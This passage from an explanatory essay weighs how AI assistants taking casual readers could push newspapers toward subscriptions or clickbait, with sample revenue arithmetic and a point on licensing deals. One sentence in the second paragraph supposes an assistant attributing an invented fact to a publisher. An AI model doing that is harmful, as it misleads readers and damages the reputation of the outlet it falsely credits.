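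Subscriptions can reverse the result. If each visit earns one cent from advertising, the extra 2,500 visits bring in $25 a month. But if three subscribers who pay $10 a month cancel in annoyance, the newspaper loses $30 a month. A newspaper that expects AI assistants to take its casual visitors may therefore focus on people who will pay for reporting they trust. Clickbait may also become less effective over time, since Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the years went by.

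Assistants could also weaken the reward for accuracy. A publisher that spends money checking facts gains little if an assistant repeats them without credit, and loses some of its reputation if the assistant attributes an invented fact to it. Licensing deals that pay publishers for reliable material would strengthen that reward. The arithmetic here shows only that lost traffic could push publishers either way. Finding out how they actually respond would take data on their traffic, revenue and headlines.
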